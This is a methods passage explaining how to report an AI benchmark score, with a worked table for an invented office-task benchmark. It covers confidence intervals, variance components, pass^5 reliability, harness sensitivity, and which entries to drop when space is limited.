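An evaluator can fit the essential information into a short table. This one describes an invented benchmark of office tasks:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Generalized accuracy: success in one attempt at office tasks like these |
| Questions | 400 unrelated tasks |
| Runs | 5 in harness A, with a one-hour limit |
| Mean | 62% |
| Interval and type | 58% to 66% (95% confidence interval for new tasks of this kind) |
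| Question variance and run variance | 0.160 and 0.076 |
| Reliability | 46% of tasks solved in all five runs (pass^5) |
| Sensitivity to the harness | 55% in one run in harness B, 7 points lower (95% interval: 4 to 10) |
| Item-level results | Public file on the evaluator's website, with 2,400 outcomes, masked task numbers and topic labels |

The target comes first because it determines which readers can use the score. Someone assessing misuse needs to know the most the model can do, and the 62% score doesn't measure that.

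The number of questions and the number of runs need separate entries, because a reader who saw only "2,000 attempts" might treat the attempts as independent and halve the margin of error. The report also needs to state what the interval covers, because an interval for these same 400 questions alone would be narrower, at 61% to 63%.

The two variances help whoever plans the next test. Here, the standard error is 2.1 points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 2.0, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 1.5. NIST also considers this breakdown of the variance important context for a result.

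The reliability figure, pass^5, shows how consistent the successes are. With a mean of 62%, it could be anywhere from 9% to 62%. At 46%, about three quarters of the successes in a typical run come from tasks that the model solved every time.

The harness entry shows a difference that the main interval leaves out, since harness B's score of 55% is below the whole interval for harness A. Readers can use the file in the last entry to check every other number in the table and compare the model with others task by task. If the file isn't public, the entry should include who can get access and how.

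When space is short, a report should drop the variances first, because few readers need them and anyone can calculate them from the public file. If there is no file, the variances should stay, since readers can't calculate them from the mean. The reliability figure should be cut next, unless the model will work unsupervised, in which case that figure may be the right headline. The third cut is the result from harness B, but the report should still name harness A. The rest fits in one sentence: "The model solved 62% of 400 office tasks (95% interval for similar tasks: 58% to 66%), averaged over five runs in harness A with a one-hour limit, and the results for each task are in the public file."
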